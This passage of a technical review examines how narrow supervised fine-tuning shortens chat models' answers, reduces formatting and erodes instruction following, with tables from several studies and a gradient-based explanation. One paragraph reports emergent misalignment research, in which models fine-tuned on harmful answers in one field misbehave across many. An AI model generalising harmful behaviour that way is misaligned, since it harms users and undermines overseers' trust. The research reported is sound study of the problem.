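| Formatting | −46.5% | −41.3% | −6.9% |
| Coverage | −18.5% | −14.1% | −0.9% |
| Instruction following | −2.9% | −13.5% | −2.1% |

Gemma's answers got shorter and had fewer sentences, but the 39.3% drop in its verbosity score does not necessarily mean they lost 39.3% of their words. The score combines average length, the spread of lengths, sentence length and number of sentences. The formatting score combines bullet points, tables and emojis, of which emojis declined most consistently. Losing emojis rarely makes an answer less useful, though losing a table might.

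Coverage is the better measure of whether users lost anything. In Gemma and Llama, it fell roughly half as much as verbosity or slightly less, which suggests that the models dropped both padding and content. The comparison is approximate because the coverage questions came from other benchmarks. Small and medium-sized models accounted for most of the fall in coverage, while formatting losses were not consistently related to model size. Qwen3's 0.9% fall in coverage is too small to be evidence of a change, because results typically varied by 1.1 percentage points when the researchers repeated their judge-based measurements with other judges.

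Gemma's answers shrank the most, yet it followed explicit instructions nearly as well as before. Llama's answers shrank slightly less, but its instruction following fell by 13.5%. Both models got worse at conversations in which a follow-up question depends on earlier instructions, Gemma by 10.2% and Llama by 16.6%. So moderate shortening can leave single-turn instruction following nearly intact, though the much more severe shortening in Shi and colleagues' runs did not.

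Relative changes also depend on the starting point. A model family that writes long, heavily formatted answers can lose more length and formatting than one that writes plainly by default. The researchers note that relative scores can make models with high baselines look more stable than they are.

### Answers of more equal length

The March 2026 study consistently found that SFT reduced the spread of answer lengths as well as the average. This matters because a good assistant gives short answers to simple questions and long answers to complicated ones. A smaller spread could mean that the model adjusts its length less to the request. It could also result from shortening all answers proportionally, since making every answer a third shorter also reduces the standard deviation by a third.

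*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports figures that help distinguish between the two possibilities, but only for short factual answers like those used in training. The figures come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on trivia questions and tested on new questions from the same dataset.

| TriviaQA answers | Mean tokens | Standard deviation | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
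| Initial model | 7.1 | 4.3 | 4 to 8 tokens |
| Initial model, shown short examples in the prompt | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3 to 7 tokens |
| After LoRA fine-tuning | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4 to 5 tokens |

The mean answer length fell by a third and the standard deviation by almost two-thirds, so the answers became more uniform even relative to their shorter length. Showing the initial model short examples also reduced the mean but left the spread unchanged. Trivia answers probably should all be about the same length, so the change is harmless or even welcome here. It becomes a problem when the same uniformity carries over to requests that need a longer answer.

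### Medical advice before and after

In the March 2026 study, SFT on a specialty also made some answers in that specialty worse. The researchers gave patients' questions from AskDocs, an online medical forum, to each model before and after training on the medical mixture. GPT-4o-mini then chose between the two unlabeled answers. A win rate below 50% means that it chose the initial model's answers more often. The first column gives the change on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, after SFT on the legal mixture.

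| | LegalBench after legal SFT | AskDocs win rate after medical SFT | AskDocs win rate after medical DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.7% | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.2% | 30.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.2% | 35.1% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 36.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.6% | 8.9% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.5% | 13.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | +1.2% | 13.4% | 78.2% |

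All seven models lost to their original versions after SFT, three of them more than 85% of the time. The medical training data came from flashcards, question answering and classification tasks. It taught models to get medical facts and labels right, which is a different skill from advising a worried patient. The judge may also have marked answers down for being short, since automated judges tend to prefer longer ones. However, the Qwen3 family also had low win rates, even though it had become only slightly less verbose in the legal runs.

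The two Llama models differ widely, at 36.7% and 8.9%, so a family average can hide large differences. A model's style can also suffer when it gains little from training. The Gemma models improved by less than 2% on LegalBench after legal SFT, yet the family's verbosity fell by 39.3%.

### DPO changes style less

DPO changed the models much less than SFT did. After DPO on the legal data, verbosity fell by at most 6.7% in any model family, compared with 39.3% after SFT. The high AskDocs win rates after medical DPO are less impressive than they look, because that training used preference pairs of the same kind as the test questions.

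Besides using a different loss, the original DPO runs had more data than the SFT runs and one-fifth the learning rate. The researchers therefore ran a comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average score across the test suite fell by 2.7% after DPO and 12.7% after SFT. The loss probably accounts for much of that gap, since DPO, unlike SFT, measures its changes against the initial model. But the researchers did not match the length of the training answers, and the average covers skills as different as mathematics and citing sources, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in verbosity comes from the loss.

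### One model family, two very different results

In the March 2026 study, Qwen3's instruction-following score fell by only 2.1%, averaged over three models. In Shi and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-4B's IFEval accuracy fell by 54% of its initial value after fine-tuning on the engineering data and by 41% after the biomedical data. The two groups used different releases of the 4-billion-parameter model, and one of the scores includes a second benchmark, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. Qwen3 models are evidently not stable under all fine-tuning.

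The training differed in several ways at once:

| | Shi and colleagues | March 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 9,600 | about 60,000 |
| General examples among them | none | about half |
| Content | single facts, in answers of about 30 tokens | varied legal or medical tasks, plus general requests |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Passes through the data | one | one |

Any of the differences in content, mixture or learning rate could have protected Qwen3 in the larger study. A tenfold higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, and a dataset of only short answers never trains the model to write long ones. The two studies show that the loss is large and occurs in several model families and with more than one subject. But a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of content, mixture and learning rate, so it can't show which was responsible.

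The effect of RLHF is equally hard to isolate. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation from a larger model and then by reinforcement learning, partly with reward models built from human feedback, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 3 family lost about as much verbosity and formatting as Llama 3, for which Meta used DPO instead, but the two training recipes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show what RLHF contributed. However, a model can suffer this kind of loss without its own RLHF stage. Hugging Face lists none for SmolLM3, which had the largest drop on IFEval, from 71% to 9%.

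## When answers stay long or get longer

SFT trains a model to reproduce given answers, so the model's own answers should move toward the length of the training answers. The runs with the sharpest shortening fit this rule. Shi and colleagues trained on answers of about 30 tokens, or a little over 20 words, and the median IFEval answer fell from 190 words to 20. The same models still wrote two to three times as much on mathematics problems and reasoning puzzles. Training pushed answers to be shorter, but their length still depended partly on the request.

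The evidence supports the rule's prediction that training on long answers makes a model's output longer. The rule also predicts that training on short answers never does this, but there is at least one exception.

### Training on long reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its final answer, and traces from strong models can run to thousands of tokens. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* compares small models on MATH-500 with and without SFT on such traces. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 1,977 tokens per response. DeepSeek's model of the same size, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, averaged 5,770. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the averages were 1,109 and 4,078.

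These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat. The Qwen models had an output limit of about 4,000 tokens, which probably cut off some of their longest responses, while the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model could write up to 32,768. The Qwen models were also not finished chat assistants, so the comparisons don't show SFT changing a style that RLHF had produced.

The s1 models are closer to that case. Their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4,843 tokens on MATH-500. One set of traces came from Google's Gemini, and another, much longer set came from R1. Small models trained on the R1 set got stuck in repetition more often. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on that set, repetition accounted for over 60% of wrong answers, one of which contained the word "wait" 577 times.

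Much of the added length was useless. Raising the stop token's score during generation, with no further training, shortened responses by 38% to 59% without lowering accuracy:

| Model after SFT on reasoning traces | Tokens | Accuracy | Tokens, stop token raised | Accuracy, stop token raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 7B | 4,843 | 77.0% | 1,984 | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 5,870 | 80.6% | 2,616 | 81.1% |
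| DeepSeek, 7B | 4,078 | 88.2% | 2,547 | 89.0% |

The paper's explanation is that SFT treats the stop token like any other token, and each trace contains only one. It is a far smaller share of a long trace than of a 30-token answer. A model may therefore learn when to stop much better from short answers than from long ones. If so, models trained on short answers should write answers close to the training length, while models trained on long traces should sometimes keep writing after the useful work is done.

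These token counts combine the reasoning with the final answer. When the experimenters capped the reasoning at 500 tokens, the total often still reached 2,000 or more because the final answer grew. The tests also covered only the kinds of problems the traces were meant to help with, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would write a longer letter to a friend.

### A new tone from 100 examples

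Style can change after very little training. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted models to give conversational answers that would sound natural when read aloud. They had Gemini write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rephrase the answers conversationally. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 of these pairs, with five passes through the data each time. The 100-pair run used an effective batch size of 32, so it took only about 20 weight updates.

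They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score,

$$206.835-1.015\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60. With 100 training pairs, most configurations of the Llama model gave conversational answers to more than 90% of new questions. The initial model mostly failed to do so even when its instructions asked for that tone.

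This supports the idea that SFT moves a model's style toward its training answers, but it is not evidence about answer length. The Flesch score depends on average sentence and word length, so a 20-word answer and a 500-word answer can score the same. In the paper's sample training pair, the formal answer has 57 words and the conversational one has 54, so a model could fully learn the change in tone and still write almost as much as before.

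Marquardt and Brule also checked whether the fine-tuned models' answers were close in meaning to the expected ones, and found no deterioration. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the check would not have detected worse answers to unrelated requests.

Some users report much worse results with small style datasets. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on about 60 Korean examples to give them a persona. The fine-tuned models repeated phrases, returned to earlier topics after the conversation had moved on, and excessively copied patterns from the training data. One reply suggested that the training conversations might have been shorter than the real ones, or that the system message (the model's standing instructions) might have differed between training and use. It recommended fewer passes through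 the data and a lower learning rate. Another reply suggested a lower sampling temperature, which makes word choices less random.

The thread is weak evidence because it contains no measurements or comparisons with the initial models on the same prompts, and nobody in it tested the suggested causes. People whose fine-tuning went well also have little reason to post about it. Marquardt and Brule fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 9,000 examples and didn't see a decline, but they tested only single questions, and the user's problems arose partly in longer conversations.

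### Phi-3-mini and short human answers

The clearest exception to the rule comes from *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), in which Poddar, Koley and colleagues wanted to shorten chatbot answers because longer outputs use more energy. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a 4-billion-parameter chat model from Microsoft, on questions and answers from DOLLY, which has answers written by people, and GooAQ, which has answers extracted from Google's search results. They used LoRA with rank 16, trained only on the answer tokens, and made 100 passes through the data.

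| | DOLLY | GooAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Average reference answer, tokens | 68 | 27 |
| Average Phi-3-mini answer before fine-tuning, tokens | 1,445 | 1,334 |
| Ratio of generated to reference length after fine-tuning, relative to before | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The ratio of answer length to reference length rose by about a quarter on both datasets, even though the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. The rule predicts a large fall here, since the initial answers were 21 and 49 times as long as the reference answers.

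Poddar and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that pretraining on so much data had fixed the model's habits too firmly for a small fine-tuning run to change them. This is hard to accept because the fine-tuning made 100 passes through its data, while Marquardt and Brule changed a model's tone with five passes through 100 examples. If the explanation were right, answer length should also have changed little, but it increased.

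Their other explanation, that fine-tuning interfered with the model's ability to stop, is more plausible, and the initial lengths suggest that stopping was already a problem. Generation was capped at about 2,000 tokens, and an average of 1,445 is very high for questions that people answered in 68. Phi-3 models also produced a lot of irrelevant text. Across the study's five datasets, Phi-3-mini's answers were among the longest but contained only 27% of the reference wording, compared with 41% to 64% for the nine other open models.

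Failures to stop could produce the whole increase, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every DOLLY answer either stopped at 68 tokens or ran to the 2,000-token limit. An average of 1,445 tokens would then mean that 71% of answers ran to the limit, and a 24% higher average would mean that 89% did. The average would rise this much even if the other 11% matched human answers perfectly.

Several details of the experiment could have contributed to such failures:

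- Prompt format: the prompts used plain-text headings for the question and the response. If the experimenters did not also use Phi-3's own chat template, the model lacked the context in which it had learned to end its turn.
- Repetition penalty: the experimenters lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, to prevent loops. If they did use the chat template, its end-of-turn token would already have appeared in the prompt, so the penalty probably made stopping less likely too.
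- Training targets: fine-tuning software sometimes leaves the stop token out of the loss by mistake. The model then learns how a short answer begins and continues, but not that it ends.

The first two can't fully explain this, because a simple instruction worked better than fine-tuning. When Poddar and colleagues told Phi-3-mini to provide only the minimal answer, the share of its output that matched the reference wording rose from 2.3% to 11.7%. The share of the reference it recovered barely changed, so at least some answers must have become much shorter.

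LoRA is also an unlikely cause. In Shi and colleagues' runs, which included the later Phi-4-mini, LoRA fine-tuning cut the median IFEval answer to 21% of its original length.

Poddar and colleagues describe this experiment in one paragraph and don't report how many answers reached the limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short training data doesn't guarantee short output, but it only weakly supports the idea that training on short answers can teach a model to write longer ones.

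### The same fine-tuning in different model families

Qwen3 is a less extreme exception. *CapTrack*, the study of seven chat models (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, March 2026), used the same legal data and learning rate for every model. Verbosity fell by only 3.4% in Qwen3, compared with more than a third in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Qwen3-Next-80B's verbosity fell by only 4.3% after legal training, but its score for working in other languages fell by 16.4%. The small drop in verbosity therefore doesn't show that the training had little effect on Qwen3.

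The starting point may matter more. If Qwen3's usual answers were already close in length and style to the training answers, the rule would predict a small change. Percentage changes can't test this because they don't show how far each family started from the training answers. The training answers may also have been more probable under Qwen3 than under the other models, which would have limited the change too, because SFT makes smaller corrections to tokens that already have high probability.

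Qwen3-4B's losses in Shi and colleagues' runs showed that general resistance to fine-tuning is not the reason. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B changed the most of three models fine-tuned on nutrition data. It acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before training and 10.7% afterward. This drop reflects a failure to follow instructions rather than a change in answer length, but it suggests that the Qwen3 family is not unusually stable.

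The general requests in Thede and colleagues' training data may have protected Qwen3's answer length. They tested this explanation on the three mid-sized models by removing the general half of the legal mixture. Without the general data, some behaviours changed less and others changed more. The data may still have helped preserve Qwen3's answer length, but the experiment doesn't clearly support that.

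### Which predictors hold up

The length of the training answers still best predicts whether output gets longer or shorter, provided that the model also learns where those answers end. Short factual answers made output shorter in all three of Shi and colleagues' models, and long traces made it longer. Phi-3-mini's output changed in the opposite direction, but in an experiment where the model was probably already failing to end its answers.

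Training length is much less useful for predicting the size of the change. Shi and colleagues also tried RAFT, a method that rewrites some of the training answers and penalises departures from earlier behaviour. Its training answers averaged 26 to 57 tokens, not far from the 22 to 37 in ordinary SFT, yet the median IFEval answer kept 52% of its original length with RAFT and only 11% with ordinary SFT. Answers are unlikely to move further than the gap between their initial length and the training length, but the training method strongly affects how much of that gap they close.

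The number of training examples poorly predicts how much a model's style will change. A hundred examples were enough to change one model's tone, and 1,000 were enough to produce very long reasoning, but about 60,000 at a low learning rate hardly affected Qwen3's verbosity. Model family doesn't predict much across datasets either, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and changes in style.

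A developer can check for the Phi-3-mini problem by counting how many answers end with the stop token and how many reach the length limit. If the average length rises and more answers reach the limit, this suggests the model is failing to stop, whereas if answers that end normally get longer, the model has learned to write more.

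## Why a narrow dataset can change answers to unrelated questions

Training on short answers usually makes a model's answers shorter, but that doesn't explain how training on 9,600 biomedical questions can change a letter the model writes about voting. There are four main explanations. Uniform training answers may teach the model to use one format for every request. The loss may not constrain answers to other requests, so they can drift. Training may make the model more likely to stop after each sentence. Chat style may be a shallow change to the model that even a small update can disturb. All four could be true at once, since each concerns a different part of the process.

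### One format for every request

The clearest demonstration comes from a model that had never been a chat assistant. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, on a dataset where the task is always to judge whether one sentence follows from another and every answer is "True" or "False". When they then gave it trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False" after 300 training steps. After 500 steps, it gave one of those words for more than 99% of the sentences it was supposed to translate into German.

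Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. They use "format" to mean whatever the training answers have in common, such as their language, length, punctuation or letter case. Every example pushes the model towards the shared format, while the content of the examples pushes it in different directions. The model therefore learns mostly the format in the early updates, and nothing in the data trains it to limit that format to one kind of question.

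Researchers tested whether a model learns the format before the task by shuffling the labels in its training data. The answers were still "True" or "False" but were unrelated to the questions, so the model could learn only the format from them. At the start of training, the gradients from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2, because the model had learned the format first and the task later. This agrees with Zhang and Wu (2024), who found in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* that models learn facts slowly.

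The proposed remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt learns most of the format. The second freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached. The user removes the soft prompt for tasks with a different format.

| Test, one example in the prompt | Before | True/False data | True/False data, ProMoT | True/False and translation data |
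|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| WebQuestions, exact match | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| XSum, summary overlap | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| CB, accuracy (same kind of task as the True/False data) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 80.4 |

ProMoT did not reduce accuracy on the training task, which was 92.8% compared with 92.1% for standard fine-tuning. The stages had to be run in order. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score was still below 1.

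The last column comes from standard fine-tuning on a mixture of the True/False data and English-to-French translation. Adding a second format preserved most of the trivia score but not summarisation performance. The trivia result supports the idea that the data's uniform format causes the damage.

Chat models fine-tuned on short facts behave less rigidly than this. Shi and colleagues' models still wrote more for mathematics problems than for IFEval prompts, so they had not learned one length for all inputs. Answers of "True" or "False" are also about as uniform as training data can be. *Delta Activations* (2025) reports a milder form of the effect in a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on medical data. When the model was given the empty request "Please provide a response," most outputs were generic, but one was "Some patients have had no ill effects from these medications."

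The best evidence that format is only part of the explanation is the timing of a decline in one experiment. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained a Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a separate test. The model's accuracy under the changed rule improved until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, even though its accuracy under the training rule was still rising. The model had finished learning the answer format by checkpoint 50, so learning the format can't explain the later decline.

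The card game tests reasoning, but the same study has a result closer to helpful style. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a broad set of reasoning problems. The model's IFEval score fell from 61.4% at the checkpoint that did best on unrelated benchmarks to 52.1% at the end of SFT.

### No penalty for changing other answers

Format specialisation describes what the model learns. The mathematics of the loss explains why the new behaviour can spread to other requests.

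Let $h$ be a prefix, meaning a request plus the answer tokens written so far. At each prefix the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Write $a$ for the list of logits and $q=\text{softmax}(a)$ for the probabilities they produce. If the next token in the training answer is $y$, the SFT loss at this prefix is $-\log q_y$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_a(-\log q_y)=q-e_y,$$

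where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. A training step therefore raises the score of $y$ and lowers the others, in proportion to their current probabilities.

Training can't adjust these scores directly. It can only change the weights, which the model uses for every prefix. Let $J_h$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits at $h$ with respect to the weights. One small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\delta=-\eta J_h^\top(q-e_y)$. At a different prefix $h'$, the logits then change by approximately

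$$J_{h'}\,\delta=-\eta\,J_{h'}J_h^\top(q-e_y).$$

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses a decomposition of this kind to study how learning one example influences predictions on others. The product $J_{h'}J_h^\top$ measures how strongly the two prefixes are coupled through the weights. Suppose $y$ is the stop token at the end of a one-sentence answer about biomedicine, and $h'$ is the end of the first sentence of a letter. If the coupling between the stop token's scores at the two prefixes is positive, this part of the update makes the letter more likely to end there too. The loss doesn't measure this effect, because the letter isn't in the dataset.

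This is a first-order approximation for a single step, and the couplings could change during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that their overall size changed but their direction hardly did, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the initial couplings and later ones. The initial model's couplings may therefore be a fair guide to which other answers an entire fine-tuning run will affect.

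A penalty could hold other answers in place, but only where someone applies it. Shi and colleagues derive this for a KL penalty that compares the model's probabilities $q$ with the initial model's probabilities $q_0$ at a fixed prefix. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $q-q_0$. This is zero when training begins and grows as the model drifts, so the penalty works like a spring attached at that prefix. For a small weight change $\delta$, the penalty averaged over a set of prefixes $R$ is approximately

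$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{h\in R}\Big[\text{Var}_{v\sim q_0}\big((J_h\delta)_v\big)\Big].$$

The expression inside the variance is the change in token $v$'s score. If all scores at a prefix rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. A weight change that doesn't affect the probabilities at any prefix in $R$ therefore incurs no penalty to this order, however much it changes the answers elsewhere. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

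A penalty on the new training answers should therefore do little for unrelated requests. When Shi and colleagues tried one, IFEval accuracy still fell by 43.3 points, compared with 44.9 under ordinary SFT, and the median IFEval answer was 19% of its original length instead of 11%. But the drop on MATH-500 shrank from 28.0 points to 12.7. Because tasks share weights, the penalty can evidently protect some unrelated abilities, just as training can damage them, but the derivation can't be used to predict which abilities will benefit.

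The main weakness of this account is that it explains why answers to other requests can change but not why they change in a particular direction. Unprotected answers could get longer, or stay the same if the couplings were weak. The account also needs a reason why the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

Research on emergent misalignment, in which models that learn harmful answers in one field go on to give them in many others, suggests how a narrow dataset can have broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper, reports that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow field, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online account of the research, the general solution also has a lower training loss. When the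 researchers continued training a model with the narrow solution without a KL penalty, it moved to the general one.

A model might likewise learn "answer briefly" more easily than "answer briefly when the question is about biomedicine". None of these experiments measured answer length, so the parallel is only suggestive.

### Stopping after each sentence

If the general change is mostly a change in the stop token's probability, it could have a large effect on answer length. Suppose a model stops after every sentence with the same probability $s$, whatever it has written so far. The expected length is then $1/s$ sentences, as in the earlier calculation for tokens. If $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected length falls from ten sentences to two, and the chance of reaching a tenth sentence falls from 39% to 0.2%. This could result from a fairly small change in the stop token's score, because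 adding $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, to its logit at the end of each sentence raises the odds of stopping from 1:9 to 1:1.

Training on answers that end after a sentence or two makes a model more likely to stop early. *REFA* (2024), a paper on preference training, argues that answers written by people tend to be brief and that models trained on them learn to stop too early. It proposes adding a term to the loss to control the stop token's probability.

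The constant probability simplifies the arithmetic, but it is wrong in several ways. A model that has just written that it will give three reasons is very unlikely to stop after the first. The opening words also affect length, at least in reasoning models. In experiments reported in *Beyond the Opening* (2026), replacing an initial "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" shortened the average reasoning trace of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 2,600 tokens to 2,200.

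A constant stopping probability $s$ also predicts far too much variation in length. It implies a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-s}/s$, which is nearly as large as the mean when answers are long. The fine-tuned trivia answers in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* averaged 4.7 tokens, so with a constant stopping probability per token, their standard deviation should have been about 4.2, but it was 1.6. The model had learned roughly where to stop, rather than just becoming more likely to stop at any point.

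Fine-tuning also does not always make answers end sooner. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from and finds that the fine-tuned ones generally write longer texts, and that fine-tuning can make the stopping point less predictable. Phi-3-mini gave longer answers after training on short ones, which is more direct evidence against this account, although a failure to learn the stop token would explain the result.

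SmolLM3's letter is a stronger objection to the idea that fine-tuning changed only the stop token's probability. In that case, the new reply would be the old letter cut off early, perhaps after "i hope this letter finds you well". Instead, the reply was different from the first word, as the model skipped the greeting and went straight to the request to vote.

Stopping earlier would also often leave the reader without an answer. Poddar and colleagues found that about 19% of the chatbot responses they studied did not begin with the minimal answer. So a model that becomes terse but still answers the question must sometimes reorganise its responses as well as end them sooner.

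### Chat style as a thin layer

The choice of opening is central to another explanation, that chat training changes very little. An earlier study, LIMA, produced a good assistant by training a pretrained model on only about 1,000 examples. LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and chat training mainly teaches the model which format to use with people.

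Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this token by token. They had the RLHF-trained Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most probable next token. At every position, they gave the pretrained version the same request and partial answer, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

The pretrained model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" or the "1" that begins a list, along with words used in refusals and warnings. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the pretrained model's top five. Two models trained with SFT alone gave similar results.

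Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the chat style without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers written in a friendly, organised style. The pretrained Llama-2-7B wrote an average of 87 words when given more ordinary examples and 200 with URIAL, fairly close to the chat model's 247. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the URIAL answers 4.33 out of 5 on average and the chat model's answers 4.47. With the 70-billion-parameter model, URIAL scored slightly higher than RLHF.

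If examples in a prompt can more than double the length of a model's answers, it is more plausible that 300 training steps can shorten them by more than half. Under the hypothesis, a model should also keep its knowledge when it loses its style, which is consistent with the stable MMLU scores in Shi and colleagues' runs.

But these percentages understate the layer's effect on answers. The pretrained model always received the chat model's own partial answer, so it never had to produce that text itself. Also, the 7.8% of tokens outside the pretrained model's top three amount to about 23 in a 300-token answer, and a different choice at any of them could change the rest of the answer.

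Later studies agree that a few tokens have a large influence but disagree about how superficial that is:

- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that a small number of stylistic tokens could steer a pretrained model into the narrow range of continuations typical of chat models.
- *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an answer that began "To find" and then worked through the problem in steps. This structure helped the model reach correct answers more consistently, so removing it would cost more than polish.
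- *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the reasoning abilities models gain after pretraining may go deeper than style.

The training method also matters. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis on pretrained models they fine-tuned themselves. LoRA changed the models' probabilities only slightly, mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed them much more and throughout the sentence. The RLHF-trained models in Lin and colleagues' study resembled the LoRA models in this respect.

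Shi and colleagues' standard runs used full fine-tuning, so their models may have lost more than style. Yet their LoRA runs also cut the median IFEval answer to 21% of its original length. If LoRA on a chat model mostly affects how sentences begin, that change alone is enough to shorten answers severely. Confirming this would require comparing the same chat model's token probabilities before and after narrow fine-tuning. Both studies instead compared pretrained models with assistants.

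### Narrow training that makes models more helpful

A change that affects only a few tokens can still be complex. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change could be very hard. So they wrote the change by hand, as three rules that adjusted the token scores of the pretrained Llama-2-7B. One raised the stop token's score steadily as the answer grew, one penalised repeated tokens, and one changed the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts.

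They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against the same model after SFT on LIMA's 1,030 varied examples. The pretrained model won 2.4% of comparisons by itself and 24.4% with the three rules. Removing the stop-token rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other two. A crude change in when a pretrained model stops and which words it avoids can therefore provide much of what makes it usable as an assistant.

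Hewitt and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model helpful beyond the task it was trained on. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on one kind of task at a time and tested them on general instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
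| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics wrote like its training data mainly when the request resembled a mathematics problem. On most other requests, the only obvious trace was that the answers ended with four hash signs and a number, as answers in that dataset do.

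This looks like strong evidence against format specialisation, except that the model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all the games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening highly predictable. Answers of "True" or "False" are also highly predictable. A format may spread to unrelated answers when its first tokens are nearly always the same, and stay mostly within its own task when they vary. One-sentence facts presumably fall in between, since they begin with different words but all get straight to the point.

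The results offer limited reassurance about chat models. A pretrained model has almost no helpful style to lose, so nearly any training on questions and answers can improve it. A win rate of 24% is a large gain from 2.4%, but it still means losing about three-quarters of comparisons with a model trained on varied requests. Narrow fine-tuning could therefore improve a pretrained model and erode a good chat model's style by moving both towards the same mediocre level.

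Some of the experimental choices also favoured broad helpfulness. Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes through each dataset by testing the models on general instructions, whereas a company adapting a model to its own data would probably choose the number that worked best on that data. Their recipes and poems are also longer than one-sentence facts, and their length-controlled win rate partly compensates for short answers.

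One of their findings, that a model limits its new style to requests similar to the training data, doesn't seem to transfer to chat models. In Shi and colleagues' runs, training on biomedical questions shortened answers to IFEval prompts by a larger share than answers to mathematics problems or reasoning puzzles, even though the IFEval prompts include requests as unrelated to biomedicine as a letter to a friend. One possible reason is that a chat model already uses the same assistant style for all requests inside its chat template, so weight changes from training on some requests would strongly affect its answers to others. Fine-tuning a pretrained model and its chat version on the same narrow data, then testing both on the same unrelated requests, would show whether chat training lets the short style spread.

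## Experiments on which training choices cause or prevent the loss

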